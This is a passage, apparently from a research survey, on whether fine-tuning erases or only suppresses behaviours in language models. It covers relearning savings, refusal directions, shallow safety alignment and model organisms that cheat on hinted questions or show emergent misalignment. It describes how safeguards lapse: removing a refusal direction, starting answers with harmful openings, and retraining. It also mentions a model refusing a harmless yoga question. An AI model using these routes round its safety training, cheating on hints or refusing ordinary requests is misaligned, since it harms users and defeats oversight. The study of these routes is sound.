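S = (R − U)/T_0.

In the example, an S of −0.3 could come from a model that kept nothing and needed 600 extra steps to undo the suppression, or from one that kept enough to save 1,000 steps but needed 1,600 to undo the suppression. An S of zero is just as ambiguous, because erasure should produce it but deep suppression can too. A high S is therefore good evidence that the capability survived, while a low S is weaker evidence that it did not.

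Low savings may also come from general damage, because a treatment that harms a network can leave it slow to learn anything. Researchers can check for this by teaching both models something unrelated that neither has seen. If the treated model is slow at that too, its low savings are only weak evidence that the capability was erased.

It is also tempting to read S as the fraction of the capability that is left. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, show when this would be correct. Suppose memory strength grows at a constant rate v, so that learning a list for the first time takes L seconds and builds a strength of vL. After a delay, a fraction f of that strength survives, and relearning for L_t seconds adds vL_t. To reach the original strength again,

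vL = f·vL + vL_t, so that f = (L − L_t)/L.

The right-hand side is Ebbinghaus's savings. The result depends on learning at a constant rate, which Murre and Chessa think is reasonable for his data. Neural networks seldom learn that way, and may improve quickly and then slow down, or stay on a plateau for thousands of steps before a sudden gain. An S of 0.8 therefore means that relearning took a fifth of the training, but not necessarily that four fifths of the capability survived. The value can also change with the learning rate, the retraining examples and the level of performance that counts as recovery, so researchers have to keep these the same for both models.

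### Extinction in animals

Fine-tuning a model to stop doing something is closer to extinction than to the gradual forgetting Ebbinghaus measured with his memorised lists. In extinction, an experimenter trains an animal to respond to a signal and then removes the reason for responding. For example, a dog that has learned to expect food after a bell salivates when it hears the bell, but the salivation dies away if the bell then rings many times without food.

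The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, treats the loss of a conditioned response as unlearning. The association between bell and food has a strength V, and each trial changes it by a fixed fraction of the gap λ − V, where λ is the highest strength the trial's outcome can support. V rises towards a high λ when food follows the bell, and falls back towards its starting value of zero when no food comes, because λ is then zero. After enough trials without food, the dog should be in the same state as a dog that was never trained.

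This prediction is wrong, as *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) explains in a review of the ways in which an extinguished response can return:

- It may return with time alone. Pavlov discovered this when he tested one of his dogs again after a delay, according to *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* (2018). Psychologists call it spontaneous recovery.
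- A change of context can bring it back, which is called renewal. In the usual design an animal learns the response in one place, undergoes extinction in a second, and responds again on its return to the first. Researchers have found renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons, as *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) notes.
- The outcome can revive the response without the signal. A rat that has stopped fearing a tone may fear it again after a few shocks that no tone announced. This is reinstatement, and *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022) adds that it works better when the shocks come in the place where the test will be.
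- Retraining restores it quickly. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice* (2015), nine mice learned to blink at a signal. Extinction brought their responses below 5% within three sessions, and they then relearned faster than they had learned at first. The researchers called the difference "savings", as Ebbinghaus had.

The psychologist Mark Bouton argued that extinction leaves the original memory in place and adds a second that competes with it. The second memory depends more on the context in which the animal acquired it, so a change of context favours the original. Most researchers now accept some version of this, although *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* (2013) mentions evidence that erasure may also happen in some cases.

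Language models have obvious counterparts to two of these effects. A new kind of prompt is a change of context, and brief fine-tuning is retraining. Spontaneous recovery has no direct equivalent, because stored weights do not change without training. If a model's behaviour returns after a month, something besides the passage of time has changed, such as the weights, the prompts or the software around the model.

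Psychologists also use these effects to distinguish a damaged memory from an inhibited one. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* (2016) describes testing people in a new context after extinction, on the reasoning that only an inhibited memory can return. A return is strong evidence of inhibition, but if nothing returns, the memory may be damaged or the experimenters may have picked the wrong context.

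### Does retraining just teach the behaviour again?

In a relearning test, the return of a behaviour after retraining does not by itself show that the behaviour was only suppressed. Enough training will teach a capable model almost anything, so the behaviour may be newly learned. For example, if a model gives dangerous advice after 5,000 steps of training on dangerous advice, that does not show it still had the knowledge beforehand.

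Savings partly addresses this, because T_0 is the time it takes to teach the behaviour to a model that lacks it. But a suppressed model may also relearn quickly because it is familiar with the subject, the vocabulary or the format of the questions. Psychologists had a similar problem, because people get better at memorising nonsense syllables in general, so a second session may go faster however much they remember of the first. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he began to record results. Murre and Chessa list this problem among the reasons why savings went out of fashion.

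Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations, using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Zhou trained three versions of a small language model. One learned the fact. The control version was trained on text about Myrorak and about zoridium, equally often and in the same sentence patterns, but the two never appeared together. The third learned a wrong answer, that Myrorak's element is queltrium. Zhou then trained every version on the same set of other new facts until it had partly forgotten what it learned first, and retrained it on the correct answer.

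The version that had once learned the fact regained it faster than the control in all three runs. The version with the wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so practice at answering that particular question does not seem to explain the result. The saving was only about 0.7 of a step, or roughly 18% of the just under four steps that a never-seen fact took. Zhou counts only the gap between the learned version and the control, so this figure is not quite the S defined above. The advantage was greatest after about two steps and had almost vanished by the sixteenth, so a tester who looked only at the end of retraining would have missed it.

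Zhou's model had only partly forgotten its facts and still slightly favoured the right answers when retraining began. Its advantage in relearning persisted after adjustments for this head start. The study shows that fast relearning can depend on one particular fact, at least in one small model, but it doesn't show how much of a behaviour survives when developers deliberately suppress it. Researchers can also answer the objection by retraining a model on some of the removed facts and checking whether others come back, since the retraining could not have taught those.

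### The model that never learned

Both savings and probes need a model that never had the material as a baseline. Unlearning research also uses such a model to define success. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the ideal unlearned model as one retrained on all the original data except the part to be forgotten. The aim is to minimise the distance D(p_u, p*) between the treated model's output distribution, p_u, and the ideal model's, p*.

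This comparison is usually impractical for a large model. Researchers would have to find every passage that taught the unwanted material, including paraphrases and hints, and then repeat pretraining without them. Most therefore work with small models, invented facts or artificial languages, where they control what the model has seen.

Even with a suitable model for comparison, it is hard to say how similar two models must be to count as equivalent. Zhou had planned to treat two versions of a model as equivalent if a standard measure of the distance between their answers fell below 0.03, but it never did. Zhou then found that models with identical training histories were at least 0.040 apart when their training started from different random seeds, so they would have failed the planned test too.

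The definition also concerns only outputs. A treated model could match the ideal one on every question and still have the capability in its weights. Zhou cites earlier work by Lee and colleagues in which a model trained to match the outputs of a never-exposed model recovered the capability faster than the never-exposed model could learn it. Researchers therefore need to retrain both models and compare how quickly each gains the capability before they can call it erased.

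### Correcting relapse for drift

Developers often want to know whether a suppressed behaviour will return when somebody trains the model further for an unrelated purpose. They measure the behaviour before and after the extra training and call the increase relapse. But the extra training may encourage the behaviour in any model, including one from which nobody has tried to remove it. Developers have to subtract this general change, called drift, from the increase they measured.

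Suppose a treated model shows an unwanted behaviour on 10% of prompts, and after further training on harmless material it does so on 18%. The relapse appears to be 8 percentage points. The untreated model goes through the same training, and its rate rises from 40% to 46%. Six of the 8 points are what the training did to a model with no suppression to lose, so the corrected relapse is

(18 − 10) − (46 − 40) = 2 points.

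The treatment originally lowered the rate by 30 points. It seems to have lost 27% of that effect without the correction and about 7% with it.

Ebbinghaus had a similar difficulty. He learned more slowly late in the day, so when in the evening he relearned a list he had learned in the morning, part of the extra effort came from tiredness, not forgetting. He reduced his relearning times to allow for this, but admitted he had too few tests to do it accurately.

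Subtraction also has a weakness, because it assumes that the same training would move a model at 10% and a model at 40% by the same number of points. Many statisticians would instead compare odds, the chance that the behaviour occurs divided by the chance that it does not. In the example, the treated model's odds nearly double, from 0.11 to 0.22, while the untreated model's rise by 28%, from 0.67 to 0.85. On that scale, most of the relapse remains after correcting for the untreated model's rise.

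This choice can change a study's results. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted the drift of the untreated model, the apparent relapse in one of their two models shrank to within the variation between random seeds. In the other model, the method with the largest relapse in percentage points did not have the largest on the odds scale. A method that pushes a behaviour close to zero tends to look stable in points but fragile in odds, since a rise from 1% to 3% is only 2 points but roughly triples the odds.

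## What changes inside a model when fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour?

A relearning test shows how quickly a behaviour comes back, but little about how fine-tuning changed the weights to suppress it. This is hard to find out in a large language model because nobody has a full list of what the model learned in pretraining. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by training small networks on an artificial language they designed. Because they knew every rule, they could leave some out of the fine-tuning data and track what happened to each rule.

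### A language with half its rules removed

The language builds each sequence as a tree. It starts from one of 24 symbols, which a rule replaces with a pair of symbols. Further rules replace each symbol in the pair with another pair, and after four levels there is a row of 16 symbols. The network receives only this bottom row. In the main experiment, every symbol had six rules at each level, so six equally likely pairs could stand for it, in effect as synonyms. No pair stands for two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the bottom row to the whole tree.

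The researchers pretrained the networks on the full language, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. They left the other three out of the fine-tuning data but did not penalise them.

They then measured separately whether a network still used the deleted rules and whether it could still interpret them. To test use, they had the network generate sequences and counted how often a deleted rule appeared. To test interpretation, they gave it sequences whose earlier parts contained deleted rules and had it predict a last symbol that followed from the kept rules, which a network can do well only if it identifies what a deleted pair stands for. They also compared the network's activations for two versions of a sequence, identical except that one had a deleted pair where the other had a kept synonym. If the network still treats the two as synonyms,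 its activations should be almost the same.

Before fine-tuning, about half of the rules in the text the networks generated were ones the researchers were about to delete. Fine-tuning soon brought this share close to zero, but the networks' understanding of these rules lasted for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the activations for synonyms stayed nearly identical and predictions from sequences with deleted rules stayed close to the best possible, before both got worse together.

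In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring too much from the presence of information in a network. The prediction test addresses this concern because here the network was using the information.

Luo and colleagues also gave fine-tuned networks the first half of a sequence, including deleted rules, and had them generate the rest. The networks interpreted the deleted rules correctly but continued almost entirely with kept ones, much as a model might answer a French question in sensible English.

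Suppression began with the rules at the bottom of the tree and moved up. With three rules kept per symbol, each level took about √3, or 1.7, times as long as the one below it, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom. A bottom-level rule determines which symbols stand next to each other, so its deletion shows very clearly in the fine-tuning data. A top-level rule is only weakly correlated with any particular symbol in the row, so its deletion shows less clearly. The researchers derived this pattern from a simplified model that is strictly valid only for the bottom level, and they regard its success at the other levels as unexplained. The loss of understanding did not follow this order. Activations for the three levels they tested began to change at about the same time, which suggests that a different process caused it.

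### Why losing the representation takes longer

The explanation that Luo and colleagues propose depends on how training moves the weights. They used Adam, a standard training method that makes every adjustment to a weight roughly the same size, set by a number called the learning rate, η. If successive adjustments all push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the direction varies at random, most of the movement cancels out and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance d is therefore

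t = d/η for a steady push, and t = (d/η)² for random movement.

Each fine-tuning step pushes the network towards the kept rules, and this steady push should cause the suppression. But the data don't push the network to keep or destroy its representation of the deleted rules. That representation should wear away only through random movement, caused by small differences between batches of examples. If this is right, the time to suppression is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to lose the representation is proportional to 1/η².

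The researchers trained networks at three learning rates spanning a tenfold range. Each process followed the scaling predicted for it and not the scaling predicted for the other. The table below applies the scaling to invented starting figures.

| Learning rate | Steps to suppression | Steps to loss of representation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Original | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
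| Ten times lower | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

A tenfold lower learning rate makes suppression 10 times slower and erasure 100 times slower. A developer might try to compensate for the lower rate by training for ten times as many steps. That would suppress the behaviour just as well, but it would bring the model only a tenth as far towards losing the representation. (Both extremes in the table together span a hundredfold range, which is wider than the one Luo and colleagues tested.)

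Another test changed the loss so that it ignored any symbol to which the network already assigned a very low probability. This removed the steady training pressure once suppression was complete. The networks stopped getting better at avoiding deleted rules, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before. So continued pressure to suppress the behaviour does not cause the decay.

### Relearning between the two timescales

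Luo and colleagues took networks from different points in fine-tuning, retrained them on the full language, and counted the steps each deleted rule took to return to 90% of its original frequency. Networks that had suppressed the rules but not yet lost their representations regained those at the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them, with the largest advantage at the top level. Once the representations had decayed, only the top-level rules returned faster than in a randomly initialized network.

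The bottom-level rules are the exception. Their savings were negative throughout because undoing the suppression took longer than learning such simple rules from scratch. As fine-tuning went on, the deleted rules kept getting less probable and the suppression became harder to undo, so relearning slowed at every level before the representations began to decay.

These results come from one random seed, and the baseline, a network with random weights, is not ideal. It has to learn the whole language, including the three rules per symbol that the fine-tuned network kept using, so part of the fine-tuned network's advantage may come from already knowing those rules. A network trained only on the kept rules would be a better baseline.

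### A model that stopped writing French

The researchers did use that kind of baseline in an experiment with natural language. They trained a model with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. This resembles the invented example of a bilingual model that stops answering in French.

The model had almost stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of fine-tuning. A test of whether it could still make sense of French compared its activations for ordinary sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. A model that understands a language should respond differently to the two. For French, the difference began to shrink only after about 100 steps.

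Retraining on both languages gave a matching result. After 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it relearned French nearly as slowly as a model that had only ever seen English, so the French was almost gone as measured by savings in relearning. An English-Turkish model could also stop writing a language while still representing it, so the result does not depend on how much English and French have in common.

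Fine-tuning came close to erasing one of the model's two languages in 1% as many steps as pretraining, which had lasted 100,000 steps with batches of the same size. The gap between suppression and erasure was much narrower here than in the artificial grammar, and this may help explain why the speech network that lost its German showed savings of only 0.14.

Applying these step counts to a large commercial model would be risky. Luo and colleagues ran each bilingual fine-tuning only once. The largest models they tried were the 0.5 and 1.5 billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing programs. They fine-tuned these to use a single style of indentation or text formatting, and found a similar separation only "in limited cases". They also studied only one kind of fine-tuning, in which the training examples come from a narrower range than before. Safety fine-tuning often uses rewards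 or examples of refusals, and the study does not show how either would affect the slower process.

### The "wrapper"

The idea that fine-tuning leaves old capabilities mostly intact is a few years older. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning that stops a network from doing something deletes the capability, makes the network rely on a different one, or adds a small modification on top of the old one.

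In their main experiment, the researchers trained networks to count how often a letter occurs in a string, using many examples of counting *a* and very few of counting *b*. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b* in strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

The networks appear to have kept their ability to count *a* and learned a small addition that suppressed it. They counted *a* badly after fine-tuning, but when the learning rate had been low, removing between 5 and 15 neurons (the small units that make up a network's layers) was enough to improve their counting again, though it made them worse at the new task. A probe could still read the number of *a*s from the activations. Jain and colleagues called the small addition a "wrapper".

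They tested the idea on models that write short children's stories, by fine-tuning them to stop including plot twists. The most effective of their three procedures reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model trained only on stories without twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the model that had previously written twists and 31% for the other. By 3,000 steps, the shares were similar, at 75% and 81%.

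These experiments used learning rates a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate, and Jain and colleagues note that low rates are normal in fine-tuning. According to the scaling that Luo and colleagues found, such rates favour suppression over erasure. The wrapper may therefore result partly from how developers usually fine-tune and how early in fine-tuning researchers examine the model.

Later studies support the claim that the change is small, but they found it spread across more than a handful of neurons. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to produce less abusive text. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A standard toxicity score fell by more than half, while the weights hardly changed. Lee and colleagues concluded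 that the capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed", because the parts of the network that promote abusive words were still there after training but ordinary prompts activated them less.

Quietening those few toxic neurons explains only part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took a copy of each model from before DPO and set only its toxic neurons to the activity they had after DPO. In four models, including GPT-2, this reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type, about half of which pushed towards toxicity and half away from it, with a net effect away. The old capability survives on this account too, but no single component is the wrapper.

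*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety fine-tuning changes the weights mainly along a few directions, and that these changes affect how the model processes unsafe requests much more than how it processes safe ones.

### The first few words of an answer

A suppressed behaviour may also survive because fine-tuning changed only the beginning of the model's answers. Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

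Researchers compared chat models with the base models they were built from, which had been pretrained but had no safety training. They ran both kinds of model on the same harmful answers and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each token. The predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, a chat model predicted much the same continuation as its base model and would often continue the answer.

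A base model can also be made to look safe by changing only how its answers begin. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were made to start with an apology and a refusal. Pretraining had already taught it how a refusal normally continues, so safety training only had to make that opening more likely.

Qi and colleagues think the usual training data encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't begin by complying and then stop, so the model gets no examples of stopping partway. Training with rewards scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces enough of a harmful answer to score low for it.

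*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why fine-tuning changes the opening of a response and little of the rest. The loss for a token that the model gave probability p is −log p, and it pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a later word 0.95. The push is then 0.98 on the first word and 0.05 on the later one, about a twentieth as strong.

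Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off well below certainty, so the proof describes an idealised version of what happens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for the same imbalance: early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive a training signal from all of them.

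Developers can design training to affect later parts of an answer too. Qi and colleagues did this by adding examples that start with a harmful answer and turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) spread the change over more tokens by training a model to assess a request before deciding how to answer, though it still describes safety training in current models as shallow.

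A model's behaviour a few sentences into a harmful answer is also an unreliable guide to what it represents internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers partway through by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A probe on the activations at those tokens could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more easily the further the answer had gone. The models therefore still had a clear internal signal of harm when they were no longer acting on it.

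### Refusal as a single direction

A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two such points has a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) calculated the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, for each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights.

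"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" found one direction in each model's activations that seemed to control refusal. Removing that direction mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and had little effect on its other abilities. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests as well. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

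This is strong evidence of suppression, because it avoids the objection that a relearning test may teach the behaviour again. The researchers did not train the models on harmful answers or show them any, so the models must already have been able to write what they wrote once the direction was removed.

Later work complicates that conclusion but does not overturn it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 sets of requests, covering reasons for refusal from hate speech to missing information. Each set had its own direction, and most pairs of directions had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of these directions increased refusals by about the same amount, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. Removing the direction for safety refusals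 largely stopped those refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they would normally decline for other reasons, such as tasks a language model cannot carry out.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two other findings, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from the direction for refusing, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful after it has been stopped from refusing. Describing refusal as a single direction is therefore too simple.

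### When fine-tuning does destroy representations

The experiments on the artificial language suggest that fine-tuning can erase a behaviour, rather than only suppress it, under several conditions. Long training and a high learning rate both allow more random movement to accumulate. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can speed up the loss. It draws the weights away from their pretrained values over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. This is 100,000 steps for a learning rate of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.1. Luo and colleagues found that the representations disappeared sooner when this period was shorter than the time they would otherwise have lasted.

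Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values had the opposite effect. A weak pull delayed the loss, and a strong one prevented it throughout a very long run. Neither affected suppression much, since suppression requires only a small change in the weights.

This creates a difficulty for developers who want erasure. Many of them add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Luo and colleagues applied theirs to the weights. The penalty usually applies to the model's output probabilities instead, but Yang and colleagues think even this form is probably why DPO moved the weights so little. A penalty that protects what developers want to keep is likely to protect the unwanted capability too.

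The relation between the old task and the new one may also matter. In the letter-counting experiments, Jain and colleagues found that a probe became worse at reading the old count only when two conditions held together. The learning rate had to be the higher of the two they tested, and the old skill had to be only weakly relevant to the new task, helping just because the training strings happened to contain one more *b* than *a*.

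### Repairing the damage by editing weights

Developers who fine-tune a model for one purpose often unintentionally damage its other abilities. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on seven tasks each and tested them on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three percentage points. In the worst case, a Qwen model fine-tuned on medical questions dropped from 93.0% to 1.1% accuracy on school mathematics problems.

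Abro and Tahir's repair involves no further training. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a table of changes for each part of the network. Each table is a sum of simple patterns, whose strengths are called singular values. Abro and Tahir assume that the few strong patterns contain what the model learned for its new task and the many weak ones are noise left over from training. They keep only the patterns stronger than a threshold (about 2.9 times the median strength for a square table) and add them back to the original weights.

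On average, this repair recovered 80.9% of the losses in the damaged scores, while the models kept 97.3% of their accuracy on the new task. In the mathematics case it recovered 87.6% of the loss, which brings accuracy back to about 82%. This success fits the view of Luo and colleagues that random movement of the weights causes much of the harm in fine-tuning. However, the method is less selective than it may sound, since simply blending the old weights with the new ones recovered 76.3% of the losses and did better than the repair in the mathematics case. The repair's main advantage was that it preserved more of fine-tuning's improvements on other benchmarks.

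These recoveries do not prove that the abilities survived in the fine-tuned model. The repair starts from a copy of the original weights, where the abilities were never damaged, and someone who had only the fine-tuned model could not carry it out. A fall to 1.1% could also be suppression, if the medical training changed how the model approaches a question, and benchmark scores alone are not enough to distinguish suppression from erasure.

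Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. After one of the Qwen models was trained on a set of common-sense puzzles, its refusal rate fell from 96% to 81%, and the repair raised it to 94.5%. In the model trained on medical questions, fine-tuning raised the rate from 95% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%, below its original level.

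## Does further training bring a suppressed behaviour back?

Developers often go on training a model after they have suppressed an unwanted behaviour. They may teach it new skills or adapt it to a customer's needs, and if they publish the weights, other people can fine-tune it as they like. Any of this could undo the suppression without anyone intending it. (A behaviour can also return with no further training, when the setting changes.)

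In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, Luxi He, Pengcheng Jiang and colleagues built two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show one fault so that researchers can study it. They suppressed the fault in several ways, trained the models further and measured how much of it came back.

### A fault with a trigger and a fault without one

The first organism is trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints. The researchers took 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and put a hint naming a wrong option before 80% of them. The hint might be a professor's supposed opinion or a line of code from an automatic grader. In the training answers, a mention of the hint interrupts the reasoning, which then ends with the hinted option.

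The exploit rate is how often a model switches to a wrong option when a hint points to it, counting only questions the model gets right without the hint. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before this training and 70.3% after it.

For the second organism, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier found that such training can make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. One answer suggested expired medications to a user who felt bored. A second model, used as a judge, rated 29.5% of the organism's answers to eight open-ended prompts as misaligned, against about 1.5% for the original model.

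The first fault has a known trigger, so the researchers could target it directly with 1,000 new questions containing misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. Nothing in particular triggers the second fault, so they had to use 500 general safety questions with responsible answers.

### How PEARL works

The simplest treatment was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the good answers. Another was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of training with rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, and the training program compares their scores. An answer with score r has the advantage

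A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

Suppose a right answer scores +1 and the hinted one −1. If three answers out of four are right, each of them has an advantage of about 0.58 and the fourth has −1.73. If all four are right, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. Once a model has mostly stopped cheating, the answers in nearly every group are all right. It then gets no practice at recovering after a bad start. Suppression is often weak there, because fine-tuning tends to change little beyond the first few words of an answer.

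The researchers' own method, PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), provides that practice. For the cheating organism it works as follows:

1. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question from the organism and store those that end in the hinted option.
2. They may first give the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning on good answers, though this step is optional.
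3. For each question, the training program sets up three starting points. One is the question alone. The other two add the opening of a stored bad answer, cut off at a random point within its first 256 tokens.
4. The model writes four continuations from each starting point.
5. The program scores only the continuation, with +1 for the right option and −1 for the hinted one. It ignores any other wrong option, because otherwise training could reward a random mistake for not being the hinted one.
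6. It compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point, so that the easy starts do not drown out the hard ones, and adjusts the weights.

For the insecure-code organism, the judge's rating replaces the +1 and −1. The idea comes from imitation learning, where a learner who has only copied an expert's error-free performance may not know what to do after a mistake.

### How much of the behaviour came back

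The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B. The last two columns are separate tests, each starting from the suppressed model.

| Method | Just after suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL gave the lowest rate in every column. Even after 2,000 cheating examples, the model followed misleading hints less often than the original GPT-OSS-20B had.

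It is harder to tell whether PEARL's suppression is more durable or only starts from a lower rate. Further training on the reasoning data roughly doubled the odds of cheating after either PEARL or supervised fine-tuning. Training on the cheating examples multiplied them by about 14 after PEARL and 9 after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison also has no figure for the original model after the same reasoning data, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise, if any, is drift unrelated to the suppression.

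The insecure-code organism provides better evidence. After 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the misalignment rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8% with supervised fine-tuning, from 3.2% to 6.3% with GRPO, and from 1.0% to 1.7% with PEARL. Here PEARL's rise was the smallest in odds as well as in percentage points. The judge had also supplied PEARL's rewards, so He and colleagues repeated the ratings with three other judges. PEARL's rate stayed below 1.5% with all of them.

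They also trained the original model on the same insecure code, and its rate reached 26.5%. The models given any of these three treatments therefore became misaligned more slowly than one that had never been misaligned. This means the savings in relearning were negative, so the partial return of the behaviour doesn't show that much of it had survived. The safety training seems to have made these models harder to misalign.

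Unrelated reasoning data did not revive emergent misalignment. With supervised fine-tuning, the rate even fell, from 3.6% to 0.9%.

Showing the model bad openings does not alone explain PEARL's advantage. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the same openings, each followed by a fixed sentence of correction and a good answer, the models relapsed nearly as much as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, to 35.4% on hints and 12.5% on insecure code. Extra computation does not explain the advantage either. PEARL generates up to three times as many answers as GRPO, but when GRPO generated the same number, its misalignment rate after 18,000 examples was 1.5%, against 0.1% for PEARL.

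In one case, on Alibaba's smaller model Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning lasted better than PEARL. Both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the rate was much lower with supervised fine-tuning. Training on reasoning data also raised the rate less with supervised fine-tuning, from 3.9% to 4.5%, compared with 1.6% to 4.0% with PEARL. He et al. suggest that supervised fine-tuning did well because its examples target the hint directly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B had the same kind of examples and relapsed further with supervised fine-tuning than with PEARL.

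### Hints in ordinary chat models

The cheating organism learned most of its fault from 2,000 examples. Ordinary chat models also follow hints, though nobody deliberately taught them to. Gupta and colleagues tried to suppress this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, comparing four kinds of consistency training, which trains a model to give the same answer with and without the hint. One kind trains the model to copy the answer it gives without the hint. Two make its internal activity match what it would be without the hint, and the last uses rewards.

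They then fine-tuned the treated models for 125 steps on harmless instructions. On Gemma, the four methods seemed to lose 19% to 45% of their improvement, but the researchers found no clear relapse after correcting for drift. On Llama, the largest corrected loss was 16%, for one of the methods that match internal activity. This loss was positive in every seed, but its uncertainty interval included zero.

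These are short tests with wide intervals. The harmless instructions also came from the same file as some of the training data for the method that copies unhinted answers, which may have made that method look more stable than it is.

The models still had the mechanism for following hints. The same researchers had earlier identified a few attention heads (parts of the network that move information from one place in the text to another) that carry a hint to the answer. Resetting these heads to their activity without a hint corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. A mechanism can thus stay in use after suppression without causing a clear relapse, at least over 125 steps.

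The training did not teach the models which hints to follow. On questions a model got wrong without a hint, following a correct hint would have helped, but correct hints lost about as much influence as misleading ones. Under each of the four methods, a model best meets the training goal by ignoring all hints, and 80% of the training hints were wrong. The researchers tried changing the training answers to reflect whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the suppression without making it selective.

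This may also affect relapse. If the hints in later training are usually right, the model could start following hints again, including bad ones, because it hasn't learned to tell good hints from bad. None of these experiments tests that directly. PEARL could have the same weakness, since He and colleagues used only misleading hints.

### Refusals can lapse too

Fine-tuning teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and later training can suppress this behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave chat versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Afterwards the models gave no unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful requests.

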